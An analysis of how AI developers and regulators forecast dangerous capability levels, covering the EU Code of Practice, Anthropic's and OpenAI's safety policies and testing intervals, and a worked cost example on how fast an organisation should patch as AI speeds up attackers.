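The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company that signs it to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and make its best efforts to collect relevant evidence after releasing a model.

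The Code also requires an "appropriate" safety margin but leaves its size to the company. In setting the margin, the company has to take into account improvements after the test, weak elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose past estimates consistently gave dates that were too late should therefore use a larger margin.

Companies must give the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a better model is due within a month. They also review their whole framework at least once a year, considering the models they expect to develop over the next 12 months. If time horizons double every four months, companies need to plan for an eightfold increase over that period.

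The duty to estimate dates comes without a scoring rule, so it's unclear who would check whether the estimates were good. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called for a technical foresight unit. Such a unit could compare companies' estimates with what happened, as forecasting tournaments do.

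Developers can at least use METR's (2025) sample safety framework as a template. It is based mainly on the Code and includes a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

### Company policies

Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in training scale. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that its methods could not confidently predict the buffer and that it had relied partly on rough estimates, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). By Ho and colleagues' dating, progress had sped up six months earlier, so Anthropic began testing less often when faster progress required more frequent tests.

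Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between reports. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The rules for Risk Reports set no numerical safety margin.

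One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on a forecast. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate, and if automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. METR's interval for the recent acceleration at Anthropic includes a doubling, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's baseline may also differ from the policy's.

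A margin is useful only if crossing the alarm level leads to action. In its policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally. The safety goals in its public roadmap are not hard commitments either, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic says missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

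OpenAI ties its tests to stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. Testing by stage catches jumps in capability between models better than testing on fixed dates, but it can still give little warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, confirmed that level 25 days later, on 1 September, and the release began two days after that.

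These levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California law. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself.

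Company safety policies go out of date quickly when AI progress is fast. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared these policies in November 2025, when Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025. If time horizons doubled every four months, those of leading models would have grown about 12-fold between that version and December 2026, and about 30-fold since the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

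### Three ways to plan software updates

Peter Haigh writes in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. For example, an organisation has to decide how fast to install security updates, given that AI may help attackers exploit newly announced flaws sooner.

Suppose a company takes 14 days to install updates, and attackers currently need 14 days to exploit a new flaw. The company forecasts a 50% chance that attackers will need five days next year, a 25% chance that they will still need 14, and a 25% chance that they will need only one.

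A five-day update process costs $200,000 and a one-day process costs $500,000. For every day the company takes longer than attackers, its expected losses over a year rise by $150,000. The company can also wait and pay $20,000 to watch for warning signs. If it sees one, it buys whichever process it then needs, but installing it takes four months.

| Plan | Forecast too high: attackers need 14 days | Forecast right: 5 days | Forecast too low: 1 day | Expected cost |
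|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the forecast | $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | $350,000 |
| Prepare for the upper range | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Wait for warning signs | $20,000 | $670,000 | $1,170,000 | about $630,000 |

("Too high" means that the company expected AI to help attackers more than it did.)

Waiting is by far the cheapest plan if the forecast was too high, and the most expensive otherwise. In the worst case, the company pays $20,000 for monitoring and $500,000 for the one-day process, and loses another $650,000 during the four months when attackers are 13 days faster.

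Preparing for the forecast has the lowest expected cost here. If each day of exposure cost more than $300,000 a year, as it might for a hospital or a bank, preparing for the upper range would be cheaper. Waiting is cheapest only if the chance that attackers stay at 14 days is above about 70%, with the other two outcomes kept in the same proportion to each other.

The company can do better still by combining plans. It could buy the five-day process now, pay for monitoring, and arrange in advance for an upgrade to the one-day process, so that upgrading takes only a month. If the upgrade costs another $300,000, the expected cost falls to about $308,000, because the company pays for the upgrade only if it needs it.

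The example covers only one year, but a faster update process would remain useful in later years, which strengthens the case for preparing. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also help in milder ones.

### Choosing a warning sign that comes early enough

The figures for waiting hold only if the company sees the sign as soon as attackers speed up. If the sign comes three months late, the expected cost of waiting rises from about $630,000 to $920,000. Reports of AI-enabled attacks often take that long to appear, so a company that waits for them will usually start too late.

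Test results can come earlier. Open-weight models have recently matched closed models' cyber abilities four to seven months after the closed models' release, so a test result published at release can give a company just enough time for a four-month upgrade. A result published later leaves less time. AISI published GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy result three months after the model's release. A company that started a four-month upgrade that day would finish in April 2027, at the end of the period in which an open-weight model might match Astra.

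Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such triggers in advance and tying them to things anyone can observe. They argue that security measures should respond to new capabilities, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. They also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if progress is very fast.

One suggested trigger is an AI system completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. This may already have happened on the MirrorCode benchmark, depending on whether "several weeks" means the model's working time or a person's. A trigger therefore needs to be as precise as a forecast question, specifying the measure, the success rate and who will check it.
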